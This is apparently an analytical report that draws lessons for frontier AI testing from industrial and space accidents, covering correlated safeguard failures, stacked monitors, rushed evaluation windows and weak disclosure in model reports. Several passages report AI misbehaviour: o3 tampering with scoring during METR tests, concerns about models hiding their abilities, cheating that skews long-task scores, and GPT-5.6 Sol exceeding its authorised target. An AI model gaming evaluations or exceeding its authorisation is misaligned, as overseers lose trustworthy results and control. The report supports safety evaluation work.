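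The six trailers on high ground didn't catch fire by themselves, and the CSB thinks their refrigeration was probably still running. Emergency crews burned them deliberately on 3 September because nobody could safely check or unload them. These trailers were the same kind of safeguard as those in the water, but their location made them independent of the flood.

The hazard analysis team had recorded no flood risk. Arkema's insurer had identified one in a September 2016 report, but apart from a former manager, employees at the plant seemed unaware of it. Long-serving staff couldn't remember more than two feet of water, but Hurricane Harvey brought over five feet to some parts of the site.

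Including floods in the analysis might still not have prevented the fire. The water rose above the level of a 500-year flood, and the CSB judged that industry guidance at the time was too generic or too lenient to have protected the plant. It also thought Arkema's safeguards would probably have withstood a 100-year flood. But the nearest water gauge had recorded three 100-year floods since 1994, one of them close to the 500-year level, which was a reason to consider larger floods.

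Arkema later commissioned surveys of the site's elevation and likely flooding. According to the CSB's *Status Change Summary*, the company's corporate policy already addressed floods but not other extreme weather, so the board recommended that Arkema keep critical safeguards available in such weather. A plant that only raised its generators above the highest expected flood could still lose them to wind or cold.

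### How AI companies divide the work

Frontier safety frameworks tend to set separate thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. This lets people who understand each hazard assess it, but a disaster may require a combination of abilities. A model could fall just short of the thresholds for cyberattacks and autonomous work, and still be able to sustain a moderately skilled attack for days without help. Separate tests might not measure that combination, and critics have disputed how one company handled it.

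Some frameworks do connect their risk categories. Google's, for example, links automated AI research to misalignment. But these links cover only the combinations somebody thought of.

Jackson and colleagues argue that studying capabilities in isolation can overstate a risk as well as understate it, because the harm also depends on what attackers want and how well their targets are defended. A model that scores high on cyber tests might add little danger if attackers lack something else they need.

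Abilities also tend to rise together. Suppose an attack has five steps, and assessors think there is a 50 percent chance that a new model can do any given one. The chance that it can carry out the whole attack is about 3 percent (0.5<sup>5</sup>) if the five chances are independent, but 50 percent if one underlying skill decides all five. Jackson and colleagues report that most current AI risk models assume such inputs are independent, and that this is rarely justified. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook dependence between events.

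The model that staff test can also differ from the system that people use. JPL's board reminded its engineers to "test as you fly, and fly as you test." For an AI company, that means testing a model with the tools, memory and software it will have in use. With tools, a model can carry out a plan that it could otherwise only write, see what went wrong and try again. Risk is even harder to judge when several models work together because, as Wisakanto and colleagues point out, their joint behaviour is difficult to predict from studying each one alone.

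Elicitation narrows this gap, but even a company that tests with today's tools can't test with the ones its customers will build next year.

### Layers with a common weakness

Assessors can learn little about risk from the number of safeguards around a model unless they know which events could defeat several of them at once. Theft of a model's weights is the clearest example. Monitoring, identity checks and account closures work only while the model runs on systems that the company controls, and a thief can also remove the refusals the company trained into the model. One theft would disable most of the protection against misuse, much as the flood at Crosby defeated several safeguards at once. If one team studies misuse and another studies security, somebody needs to combine their results.

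Some layers depend on each other by design. In OpenAI's monitoring of its internal models, automated detectors pass suspicious cases to more powerful systems. Imagine that the first detector misses 1 bad case in 10, and the second misses 1 in 100 of those it receives. Multiplying the two gives a miss rate of 1 in 1,000. But the second detector never sees what the first one missed, so the true rate is

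0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109

or about 1 in 9. The design still makes sense, because running the powerful system on everything would cost much more and the second check presumably reduces false alarms. It just shouldn't count as a second chance to catch what the first detector missed.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether companies make this mistake, because the frameworks set no measurable standard for safeguards against misuse. Executives who read that a model has five layers of protection may still do a rough version of the multiplication in their heads.

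### Small steps from one model to the next

Comparing a new model with the last one is efficient because staff can concentrate on what has changed, and it is often informative. If the older model has been in public use for a year without serious harm, a slightly stronger one is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in its first week. The comparison misleads when it replaces an estimate of the total risk, as in the third illustration, because "little additional risk" is reassuring only if the reader knows how much risk there was before.

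Anthropic's rule of comparing a new public model with all those it has already analysed partly addresses this. However, the baseline can still drift upwards, because each newly analysed model raises it for the next. A company could prevent this by keeping one old model as a permanent reference point or, better, by setting a limit on total risk that doesn't change when a new model arrives.

The same drift can happen across an industry when companies judge their risk relative to their rivals'. If eight companies in turn each release a model 20 percent riskier than the best one available, the public ends up with the same 4.3-fold increase in risk, though each company has added only 20 percent.

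### Building dependence into the numbers

Touzet and colleagues want AI companies to write out the full chain of events from a hazard to the harm, then estimate probabilities along that chain, including how one step affects the next. They argue that companies now often measure whatever they have a test for and describe their scenarios separately. Companies also tend to treat a benchmark score as the result, when it should be an input to the risk estimate. Touzet and colleagues suggest one arrangement in which regulators would require developers to produce these risk models, independent experts would audit them, and regulators would compare the results with limits set in advance.

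One suitable tool is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each event's probability depends on the events leading to it. For the five-step attack, the assessors could add a general skill level that affects every step. If a test showed that the model was very good at the first step, its estimated probabilities of success at the other four would rise as well.

Such models quickly become harder to build as inputs are added. Five inputs have 10 possible pairwise links, and ten inputs have 45. In a Bayesian network, an event with ten yes-or-no causes can need 1,024 probabilities, and nobody has the data to estimate them all for a catastrophe that has never happened. The networks that Jackson and colleagues discuss also can't directly represent loops, such as attackers and defenders reacting to one another. Jackson and colleagues warn that adding links can bring in so many new guesses that it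 defeats the purpose of adding them.

They suggest building several fairly simple models and comparing them. If the estimates of total risk differ but the same safeguard helps most in every model, a company can still act on that result. Because each model covers only some of the possible scenarios, its total is probably closer to a minimum than to a best estimate. That makes the results more useful for choosing between safeguards than for declaring a system safe.

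Engineers have another approach that doesn't begin with failures or probabilities. In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which grew out of work by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, analysts draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of a system and what information comes back. They then take each command and ask how it could cause harm:

- Nobody gives the command when it is needed.
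- Somebody or something gives it when it isn't safe.
- It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- It stops too soon or goes on too long.

One of the Mars Polar Lander's commands was "shut down the engines". An analyst who asks what would happen if that command came too early is led directly to the touchdown signal, even if every part is working.

An AI company could use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to examine the command to stop a model that is doing something dangerous. The monitor's alarm might reach staff an hour late, or staff might stop one copy of the model while others keep running. They might also restart it before anyone knows what went wrong. These problems arise in the connections between software and people, so testing the model alone wouldn't reveal them. Touzet and colleagues include STPA among the methods they think AI companies can adapt. STPA doesn't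 give probabilities, though, so a company would still need another way to decide which problems mattered most.

### Fault trees and the defence of PRA

Defenders of PRA can reply that none of this requires a new theory, because a properly built fault tree already handles dependence. They have a strong case. Suppose an analyst draws a tree for the loss of cooling at Crosby. Let A, B, C and D stand for separate faults in the four safeguards, and F for a flood that disables them all. Cooling is lost if every safeguard fails, and each can fail through its own fault or the flood:

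(A or F) and (B or F) and (C or F) and (D or F)

This simplifies to

F or (A and B and C and D)

The flood is now a single event that is enough to cause the accident. Analysts call a smallest set of events sufficient to cause an accident a minimal cut set, and finding these sets is one of the main reasons to draw a fault tree. Multiplying the four failure rates without checking for a shared cause is therefore a misuse of PRA. The National Research Council's audit supports this defence, since the Council recommended PRA partly because the Shuttle's separate analyses didn't give a picture of the whole.

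But the algebra works only if somebody includes F in the tree. The Arkema team recorded no flood risk, so a fault tree built from its analysis would have contained only the four separate faults and given a tiny probability. In the Mars Polar Lander case, the method's users were more at fault than the method. The experts' tree did contain the fatal event, but they set it aside, relying on a description that nobody had tested.

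Wisakanto and colleagues point out that an AI system may fail in new ways that aren't in any fault tree. This is a serious objection to using a fault tree for the model's own behaviour, but a much weaker one for the safeguards around the model, which are mostly ordinary software, locks, alarms and people on call. A company could draw a fault tree for these safeguards now by bringing together the staff responsible for monitoring, security and access and asking them which single events would disable more than one safeguard.

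## How release and launch dates cut testing short

Testing a whole system has to come late because the system must be finished first, and this makes it the easiest stage to cut. Managers usually set a launch or release date early. When design, construction or training overruns, the date doesn't move, and the testers get whatever time is left.

Suppose a company allows 26 weeks to produce a model, with 20 for training and 6 for safety testing (all invented numbers). If training takes 25 percent longer than planned and the deadline doesn't move, testers have one week instead of six, a cut of 83 percent.

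A close release date also shifts the burden of proof. When a release is months away, unfinished tests are a good reason to wait, but when it is days away and customers are expecting it, somebody has to show that the model is dangerous to justify a delay. Testers who have had only a week can rarely show that, even if it is true. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the earlier commission on Challenger criticised NASA for making a contractor show that the shuttle's last launch would be unsafe, when somebody should have had to show that it was safe.

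### What testers can find in a week

How much a short test misses depends on how long the danger takes to find. Imagine that Model A has one dangerous ability and that testers would need two months, on average, to discover it. Assume also that, as long as they haven't found it, they are equally likely to find it on any given day. The time to discovery then follows an exponential distribution, and the chance of finding the ability within *t* months is

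1 − e<sup>−t/2</sup>

| Testing time | Chance of finding the ability |
|---|---|
| 1 week | 11% |
| 15 days | 22% |
| 6 weeks | 50% |
| 2 months | 63% |
| 6 months | 95% |

So the training overrun in the first example would cut the chance of discovery from 50 percent to 11 percent.

The two-month average is an assumption with some support. Windows Central, summarising a Financial Times report, describes testers who found some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities only two months into their work, but one case can't establish an average.

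A clean result after one week is very weak evidence that Model A lacks the ability. If staff thought beforehand that there was a 20 percent chance that it had the ability, they should still put the chance at 18 percent after a week without finding it, and at about 1 percent after six months. But if testers find the ability in the first week, that is just as strong evidence as finding it in the sixth month. A short test can therefore justify stopping a release much more easily than going ahead with one.

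Real testing doesn't follow the curve exactly. Testers find the obvious problems first, so a week may be plenty for those but nearly useless for subtle ones. Ten people can search more in a week than one person. If the testers' methods can't reveal an ability at all, more time won't help. The curve also flattens, with the first week adding 11 percentage points to the chance of discovery and the twenty-sixth adding 0.6. A company can reasonably stop at some point, but one week is far too early if the danger takes two months to find.

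### Columbia and the space station deadline

Foam from the fuel tank hit the space shuttle Columbia's left wing 82 seconds after launch on 16 January 2003. The shuttle broke up on its return on 1 February, killing all seven crew members. The accident investigation board found that the launch date of a different flight, more than a year away, had influenced many decisions in the months before Columbia flew.

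NASA planned to launch Node 2, the section that would complete the American core of the International Space Station, on 19 February 2004. The station was late and over budget, and NASA risked losing political support for expanding it if the launch slipped. The plan was realistic when managers set the date in 2001. Then delays accumulated, some caused by technical problems that grounded the whole Shuttle fleet in the summer of 2002, and NASA needed ten flights in less than 16 months to meet the date.

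NASA headquarters sent managers a screen saver that counted down to the date. In monthly briefings to the head of NASA, more than half the slides typically covered how many spare days remained before Node 2. To gain days, managers reduced structural inspections of the Shuttles and some tests of station parts, and planned work over the winter holidays. By December 2002, they expected to be one or two months late anyway but kept the target date.

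Foam had come off the same part of the tank in October 2002 and struck one of the boosters. NASA had treated every earlier known loss from that spot as an anomaly, but this time managers gave it a less serious classification. They asked engineers to find the cause by a deadline that fell after the next launch, then postponed the deadline until after Columbia's launch.

#### A model used outside its range

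Photo analysts noticed the strike the day after launch. They had never seen such a large piece hit a Shuttle so late in its climb, and no camera had a clear view of the impact. That afternoon, before anyone had analysed the strike, Shuttle managers said they believed it wasn't a safety issue and could wait until after the holiday weekend. Boeing engineers worked on it over the weekend anyway.

To assess the debris strike on Columbia, engineers used a program called Crater, which estimates how deep debris will cut into the Shuttle's heat tiles. Crater had been checked against test shots with pieces of up to 3 cubic inches, but the piece that hit Columbia was about 1,200 cubic inches, or 400 times larger. The engineer who ran the program had used it only twice before and had reservations about using it here. Crater produced an estimate quickly. More capable programs existed, but Boeing and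 NASA hadn't approved them, because checking their results against test data would have taken time.

Crater predicted damage deeper than the tile was thick. The engineers discounted this result because Crater had exaggerated the damage in tests with small pieces and left out the tile's tougher bottom layer. Both points were true, but neither was evidence of what a piece 400 times larger would do.

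For the wing's leading edge, which is made of a different material, the team used a similar formula based on tests with small pieces of ice. The formula predicted that a strike at more than 15 degrees would go through, and in one scenario the foam hit at 21 degrees. The team reasoned that foam is less dense than ice and concluded that the edge would survive, when the foam had in fact broken it. Some engineers were uncomfortable with this reasoning, but nobody analyzed the strike further.

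#### "Mandatory need"

The engineers could have reduced the uncertainty with pictures of the wing from military cameras or satellites. Three separate requests for pictures went to NASA managers:

- On 17 January, the head of the photo analysts asked a Shuttle manager at Kennedy Space Center.
- On 21 January, a contractor's manager, prompted by employees who were analysing the strike, asked the head of Shuttle systems integration what it would take to get pictures.
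- Later that day, Rodney Rocha, who jointly led the team analysing the damage, emailed the engineering managers at Johnson Space Center. He asked whether they could "petition (beg)" for outside help.

The head of systems integration phoned the Defense Department on 21 January to ask about pictures of the Shuttle, and the manager at Kennedy asked the department the next morning to start planning for them. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the flight, asked several colleagues whether they had a "requirement" for pictures. None said they did, and NASA cancelled the request within 90 minutes of making it. Ham later said she hadn't known the damage team wanted pictures, but the board noted that she had never asked the team. According to notes from the time, she said NASA couldn't do anything about damage even if it saw some. She also worried that turning the Shuttle for the cameras would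 interrupt its experiments. Nobody in the flight's chain of command had the security clearance to know how good the pictures might be.

A contractor's manager told the damage team that NASA would seek pictures only if there was a "mandatory need". Most of the team couldn't tell the board what the term meant. They needed pictures to judge the damage, but they had to show that the damage was serious before they could get any.

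Managers had given the team little guidance beyond a 24 January deadline for its results. So many engineers came to its briefing that morning that some stood in the hallway. The team found no threat to the flight but stressed how uncertain its analysis was. An hour later, another manager summarised the briefing for Ham's team without showing the charts. He mentioned "a lot of uncertainty", but nobody asked a technical question, and the official minutes left out the foam strike.

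#### How much the deadline mattered

Harold Gehman, who chaired the board, said that every NASA manager denied any schedule pressure while every worker reported a lot of it, according to Cowing's *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report* (2003). The board thought the evidence favoured the workers. When a reporter asked NASA's head, Sean O'Keefe, about the February date, he replied, "I feel accountable for everything that goes on in this agency", according to SpaceRef's *Transcript of NASA Press Conference on the Space Shuttle Columbia* (2003). His reply accepted general responsibility without agreeing that the date had contributed to the accident.

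The board wrote only that the deadline "may well have subtly influenced" how managers handled the two foam strikes. Foam had been hitting Shuttles for two decades, and NASA had become used to it long before anyone set a date for Node 2. Managers who believed nothing could be done about damage might have refused the pictures under any schedule. Pictures alone would not have saved the crew either, because engineers had found no reentry path that would much reduce the heating around the damage.

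The deadline's influence shows most clearly in what managers asked about. Ham was also due to help manage the next launch, about a month later. The board found that most of her questions about the foam concerned that flight, because a serious foam problem could delay it and, in turn, Node 2. She had reread the argument for flying after October's foam loss and called it "lousy" in an email. Columbia was still in orbit, but she raised the weak argument as a problem for the next flight.

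### The restart at Institute

At a chemical plant, a deadline can also remove safeguards that an earlier hazard analysis relied on. On 28 August 2008, workers at Bayer CropScience's plant in Institute, West Virginia, were restarting a pesticide unit after lengthy maintenance when a runaway reaction burst a 4,500-gallon tank. One worker died in the explosion and another died of burns weeks later. The damage reached seven miles, according to Claims Journal (2011), and about 40,000 people had to stay indoors.

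The US Chemical Safety Board concluded that Bayer restarted the unit too early, under pressure to resume production and before workers had finished setting up the valves (Safety+Health, *CSB issues final report on Bayer blast*). Workers departed from the written start-up procedure, and the safety review beforehand was inadequate. In that review, staff check that equipment and procedures match the design before dangerous chemicals go in. It is a plant's closest equivalent to testing an AI model before release.

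Someone had also deliberately overridden a system designed to prevent a runaway reaction. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bayer Accused Of Skirting Safety* calls this the most critical of the board's findings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hazard analysis assumes such a system will fail 1 time in 100. Once workers bypass it, it fails every time, and the risk of an accident it should have stopped is 100 times what the analysis shows. A manager who consults the analysis will still see the old number.

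Besides hurry, the board blamed poor training and equipment faults, and its preliminary findings of 2009 cited outdated operating procedures. A few more days wouldn't necessarily have fixed the procedures, but would at least have let workers finish with the valves. According to a U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2017) summary, the board later recommended that Bayer's hazard analyses examine what happens when people intentionally bypass safeguards, and that they cover every phase of operation. Start-up is one of the phases when people have most reason to hurry.

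### Six months for GPT-4, days for o3

In April 2025, shortly before OpenAI released its o3 model, the Financial Times reported that the company was giving testers only days to assess it. Testers had six months to assess GPT-4. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that people involved called the tests less thorough and under-resourced, and said OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* adds that some testers had less than a week.

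These accounts came largely from unnamed sources, but OpenAI itself wrote in its system card for o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, that METR's evaluation "spanned 15 days" and used earlier versions of both models. That supports the main point of the Financial Times report, although METR had more time than the testers who were given the least.

GPT-4's six months of testing involved less work than the figure suggests, because many outside experts worked on the model only part of the time. One of them told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, for *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* (2023), that she had spent about 10 hours testing it directly. A tester with two free weeks could have done several times as much work on o3.

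A longer testing period gives testers time to think of new ideas between sessions and gives the company time to act on what they find. One of GPT-4's testers used the model to suggest a compound that could serve as a chemical weapon. He then connected the model to scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers, and it found a place to make the compound. The Financial Times (2023) reported that OpenAI was able to block such results before it released the model more widely. If the tester had found this the day before release, OpenAI would have had to delay the release or go ahead with a known danger.

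Fifteen days were enough for METR to find that o3 sometimes cheated on its tests, in about 1 percent of all attempts. In one exercise, where it had to make a piece of software run faster, it successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs. METR didn't think o3 posed a significant catastrophic risk. It also saw no sign that the model was deliberately hiding its abilities, but hiding wouldn't necessarily have shown up in the outputs METR examined, and two more weeks with the same outputs might not have settled the question.

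Time pressure also affects which tests a company runs. OpenAI had promised to test how dangerous its models could become if somebody retrained them for misuse, for example on specialised biological data. These tests require custom data, retraining and outside experts. According to The Decoder, the Financial Times found that OpenAI had run them only on older, less capable models. The safety report for o3-mini, an earlier small model, included a result from such a test for GPT-4o but not for any newer model. The slowest tests are the easiest to drop when time is short, and in this case they were also the closest to what a determined attacker would do.

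Windows Central reports that OpenAI also planned a launch party for GPT-4o before it had done the safety tests. This doesn't prove that the tests were poor, but a tester who found a serious problem would have had to ask colleagues to call off a launch they had already planned to celebrate.

### What is known about 2026

Companies publish long system cards about their newest models, but outsiders know little about how long the testing took. The table lists what is public about testing time for a few models.

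| Model | Known about testing time |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI), June 2026 | METR tested it before release; length not stated |
| Astra (OpenAI), August 2026 | several days of tests and expert assessments before the decision on its cyber abilities |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic), September 2026 | METR evaluated it in partnership with Anthropic; length not stated |
| Google DeepMind's 2026 models | no length apparently published |

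METR's public list of evaluations gives the date of each report but not how long the work took, and it includes no Google models. Public evidence therefore doesn't show whether testing windows were generally longer or shorter in 2026 than in 2025, or which company allows the most time.

METR had unusually good access to GPT-5.6 Sol but still couldn't get a stable result. It received the final version, a version without the usual safeguards, and the model's unedited reasoning (METR, 2026). METR estimates the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The estimate for Sol was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*. Good access, and perhaps more time, won't help much if the test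 itself no longer works. But finding that out takes time, because somebody has to examine the attempts and decide what counts as cheating.

METR published its findings on 26 June, the same day OpenAI released its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). At the US government's request, OpenAI first gave access to a small group of trusted partners, and it planned to make the model generally available in the following weeks. A staged release like this can give testers more time with the final version, if the company is willing to move the general release date when testers find a problem.

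That August, OpenAI did delay Astra because it feared that hackers could use the model to outpace defenders (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Several days of testing were enough to stop the release despite commercial pressure. This fits the discovery example, in which a short test is good at justifying a delay. Astra's abilities were also strong enough to show up quickly. A model whose danger takes two months to find is a harder case, because its testers would probably have nothing to report after several days.

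METR has also tried assessments that aren't tied to a launch. It ran one from February to March 2026 and another from August to October, each much longer than the 15 days it had with o3. But a company can still release a model before the assessors finish.

### Faster tests, earlier versions and longer intervals

OpenAI replied to the Financial Times that automation had made its tests more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who leads its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The reply is partly convincing, because a computer can put thousands of questions to a model overnight, and repeating a known test shouldn't take months. It has also become more convincing since 2025. If AI can now automate hacking, as the security executive Joshua Saxe told The Philadelphia Inquirer, testers can use it to search for weaknesses too.

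But in the discovery example, testers would have to search 26 times as fast for one week to match six months. That is plausible for tests that already exist, but much less so for retraining a model, running a study with human volunteers, or thinking to connect a chatbot to a directory of chemical manufacturers. OpenAI hasn't shown publicly that its automated tests find new dangers as reliably as the slower work they replaced. It could check by running the automated tests for a week on an old model whose dangers it already knows and counting how many they find.

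OpenAI also said that it tests earlier versions of a model, called checkpoints, that are nearly identical to the one it releases. A count of days before release can therefore understate the real testing time. A former technical employee called it bad practice to rely on checkpoints, since the model can still change. For example, OpenAI confirmed that the o3 it released in April 2025 was different from the preview that ARC Prize, which runs a reasoning benchmark, had tested the previous December. That preview was four months old, so the difference doesn't refute what OpenAI said about its later checkpoints. The company also gave outside assessors the final candidates for o3, although METR spent its 15 days testing earlier versions.

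Early testing is probably the best way to avoid a rush at the end, but the company still has to leave time to repeat the most important tests on the final version.

Anthropic's experience suggests that strict deadlines can make tests worse. In 2024, the company finished a round of testing three days late. According to Anthropic, the extra days let its teams improve their elicitation and get better results. It later extended its testing interval from three months to six.

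The explanation is plausible, and it also supports critics of short testing windows. If three extra days noticeably improved Anthropic's tests, cutting a window from months to days could do a lot of harm. The explanation is a weaker argument for testing half as often. If tests are evenly spaced, the latest results will now be three months old on average instead of six weeks, while the models keep improving. Testers who start two weeks before a deadline will also be just as rushed whether deadlines come every six months or every three.

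Anthropic could have kept the three-month interval and required its teams to start earlier, which would have taken more staff time. A company can handle release dates similarly, by setting a minimum testing period that begins when the final version is ready. If training overran by five weeks, the release would move back five weeks and the testers would still have six weeks. Rivals might release first, which is a real disadvantage, and the testing could become a formality if nobody was willing to act on the results. The Columbia board asked less of NASA, recommending that it match its flight schedule to its available resources and keep checking whether each deadline was adding risk.

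## From test results to the claim that a model is safe

Even testers with plenty of time end up with a score, and someone still has to argue what level of risk that score implies. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model did better on a set of tests somebody wrote.

Suppose a company tests Model A and concludes that the risk is acceptable. The full argument needs four things to be true:

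- The test measures the ability or behaviour that could cause the harm.
- The testers brought out nearly everything the model can do.
- The company decided beforehand which scores would count as safe.
- The safeguards work on the model as the company releases it.

A reviewer who is 90 percent sure of each of the four steps, and whose doubts about them are independent, should be about 66 percent sure that the whole argument holds (0.9<sup>4</sup>). The other 34 percent is the chance that the argument has a flaw, not the chance that Model A is dangerous. If the argument does have a flaw, the reviewer has to rely on other evidence.

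Companies don't always need all four. If a model plainly can't help anyone build a weapon, it needs no safeguards against that use. Until mid-2025, the leading companies mostly argued this way, so their safety claims depended almost entirely on the tests.

### High scores in reassuring reports

In June 2025, a researcher who tracks AI companies' safety practices reviewed the test reports of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The scores often looked high, and the companies rarely explained why those scores showed that a model was safe.

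In its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, Google concluded that the model lacked dangerous abilities with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, because it couldn't yet reliably get someone through the hardest stages of making one. The only scores Google published came from six multiple-choice tests, and it compared them only with the scores of earlier Gemini models. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, added the scores of human experts. Gemini beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test.

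Google's conclusion could still have been right, because answering questions is much easier than guiding a novice through months of laboratory work. But a test like this can only rule out a dangerous ability when the model does badly. Once the model does as well as the experts, the company needs other evidence. Google mentioned open-ended testing by experts in its report but didn't give the results.

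OpenAI's report on o3 had the same gap. The company wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. It published results from four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. The model scored near the maximum on one and matched or clearly beat experts on the others. OpenAI didn't explain why it considered o3 below the threshold, or what score would have put it above.

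Anthropic treated Claude Opus 4 as possibly dangerous and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as safe. It repeatedly noted that Sonnet was less capable than Opus, but both could have been over the threshold. For an earlier model, Anthropic had stated that one set of biology questions had become too easy to rule anything out. It used the same questions for Claude 4 without repeating the warning.

The review accepted that some results supported the companies' conclusions. For example, Gemini's scores on cyber tests were low enough to be reassuring. A badly explained conclusion can also be correct, and the companies may have had better evidence that they didn't publish.

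### What the reports left out

Reed and two colleagues made a more systematic comparison in October 2025. They assessed the reports on o3 (dated 16 April 2025), Claude 4 (22 May) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (27 June), which were among the most detailed of the time, against STREAM, a checklist of what a company should disclose about its chemical and biological tests. All three had helped to write the checklist. Two analysts scored most of the tests independently, all three authors settled disagreements, and the companies' safety teams could object before the scores became final.

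Between them, the reports met 16 of the 23 criteria in the comparison, fully or partly. No single report met nearly that many for any one test. OpenAI's report met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google's was 5 of 19.

None of the three reports included a sample question, a full account of elicitation, or a statement of which results would have led to the opposite conclusion. The last omission matters most, because without that statement a reader can't tell whether any score would have counted against the model.

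Small choices about a test can also hide a model's improvement. OpenAI gave o3 a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer, and o3 scored 59 percent, the same as the older o1. SecureBio, which designed the test, later gave both models a harder version in which they had to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44 percent to o1's 35. Scores on the easier version had probably reached their ceiling, which hid the difference between the models. SecureBio published its recommended method only after OpenAI's report came out, so OpenAI hadn't ignored it.

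STREAM also came out after all three reports, and it rates disclosure, not the quality of the testing. The comparison covers only one field and one kind of test. Reed and colleagues also had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed.

Companies have some good reasons to withhold details, since describing their elicitation methods might help attackers or competitors. Reed and colleagues suggest showing the full details to an independent party who can vouch for them in public. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" internally, and Anthropic publishes a threshold for many individual tests, but neither had explained how it would decide when some results were high and others low. Reed and colleagues accept that some companies prefer to weigh all the evidence together. They ask only that a company publish in advance a set of results that would worry it, and the company could revise that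 set later.

### One model, two scores

Even a well-designed test underestimates a model's abilities if the testers don't get its best work. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported scores of 0.24 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 0.21 for the version before it. METR had already measured 0.51 for that earlier version on the same tasks. Although Anthropic warned that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's, the two teams' scores for the earlier model differed by 0.30, ten times the difference between Anthropic's scores for the two models.

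The number of attempts can matter just as much. Google DeepMind reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated it to allow for several attempts and got about 0.72. If a model succeeds 15 percent of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of eight succeeds is

1 − 0.85<sup>8</sup> ≈ 0.73

The right figure depends on who is using the model. A hacker can usually see at once which attempt worked, so all eight attempts count. Someone following laboratory instructions might run out of materials after one failure, so only the first attempt may count.

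Refusals cause a different problem, because a model that won't answer a dangerous question may still know the answer. OpenAI corrects for this by counting refusals as successes, according to a passage from its GPT-6 Astra system card quoted in the online commentary *GPT-6 Astra*. If a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and refuses 30, OpenAI would record a score of 80, which is a cautious upper limit. But a later model with 45 correct answers and 40 refusals would score 85 even if it knew no more. The commentary suggests that this explains most of the few large rises in Astra's biology scores.

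In 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, but said it thought the risk of having badly underestimated its models was low. It also began tracking such gaps systematically. That helps the company's staff, but outsiders can judge the remaining gap only if they can see the record or test the model themselves.

### When safety came to rest on safeguards

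During 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI began to say that their best models might be able to help extremists make biological weapons. Their safety arguments then depended less on elicitation, since a company that assumes its model has this ability doesn't have to prove otherwise. The company instead has to show that dangerous people can't get that help through its service or steal the model's weights.

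The companies published very different amounts of evidence for this. Anthropic and OpenAI described automatic filters that block dangerous answers and reported how well they withstood attacks. Google DeepMind published almost nothing about its safeguards. xAI reported that its model answered none of the harmful requests under normal conditions and 1 percent of them when testers used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round the safeguards, but it barely described its filters. All four gave outsiders less evidence to check about theft than about misuse.

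Staff at FAR.AI, a research organisation, had already argued that a company should test each model both without its safeguards and with them (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*). Neither result means much alone, as their four combinations show:

| | Model reliably refuses dangerous requests | Model often complies |
|---|---|---|
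| **Tests find no dangerous ability** | probably safe to release, even with public weights | may be safe now, but the safeguards need work before the next model |
| **Tests find a dangerous ability** | may be safe as a restricted service, but not with public weights | needs stronger safeguards before any release |

Bowen and colleagues found that companies rarely published test results both with and without safeguards. Google tested Gemini 1.5 for dangerous abilities only with its safeguards on, even though customers could retrain the model and easily remove them. Meta described some of its cyber tests as "without guardrails", but the model still refused some requests. OpenAI's report on o1 was the best they examined because it compared the model with and without safeguards. The survey ended in early 2025, shortly before the companies began to depend on their safeguards.

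By 2026, OpenAI was releasing models that it said had crossed its highest cyber threshold. OpenAI wrote in its *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, that the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI gave its next models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, the same cyber rating and rated both "high" for biological and chemical weapons, as EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). No test score can show that such a model is safe to release, so the argument that it is safe depends on how well the protections work.

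A perfect score on a test of good behaviour also doesn't show that a model will always behave well. After an incident involving Hugging Face, OpenAI tested whether a model facing a very hard or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards did so 48 percent of the time and Astra 0 percent. That is a large improvement, but Astra's true rate may not be zero. If OpenAI had made 100 attempts (an invented figure), a model that misbehaved 3 percent of the time would still have had about a 1 in 20 chance of a perfect result. In a million such tasks, that model would go beyond its authorised target about 30,000 times.

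OpenAI made a similar point six days after the release. The change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) records an added warning that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". The company also clarified which tests it had written only after training. Readers need to know this because a model can learn during training to pass a test without behaving better elsewhere.

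### Judging without a usable score

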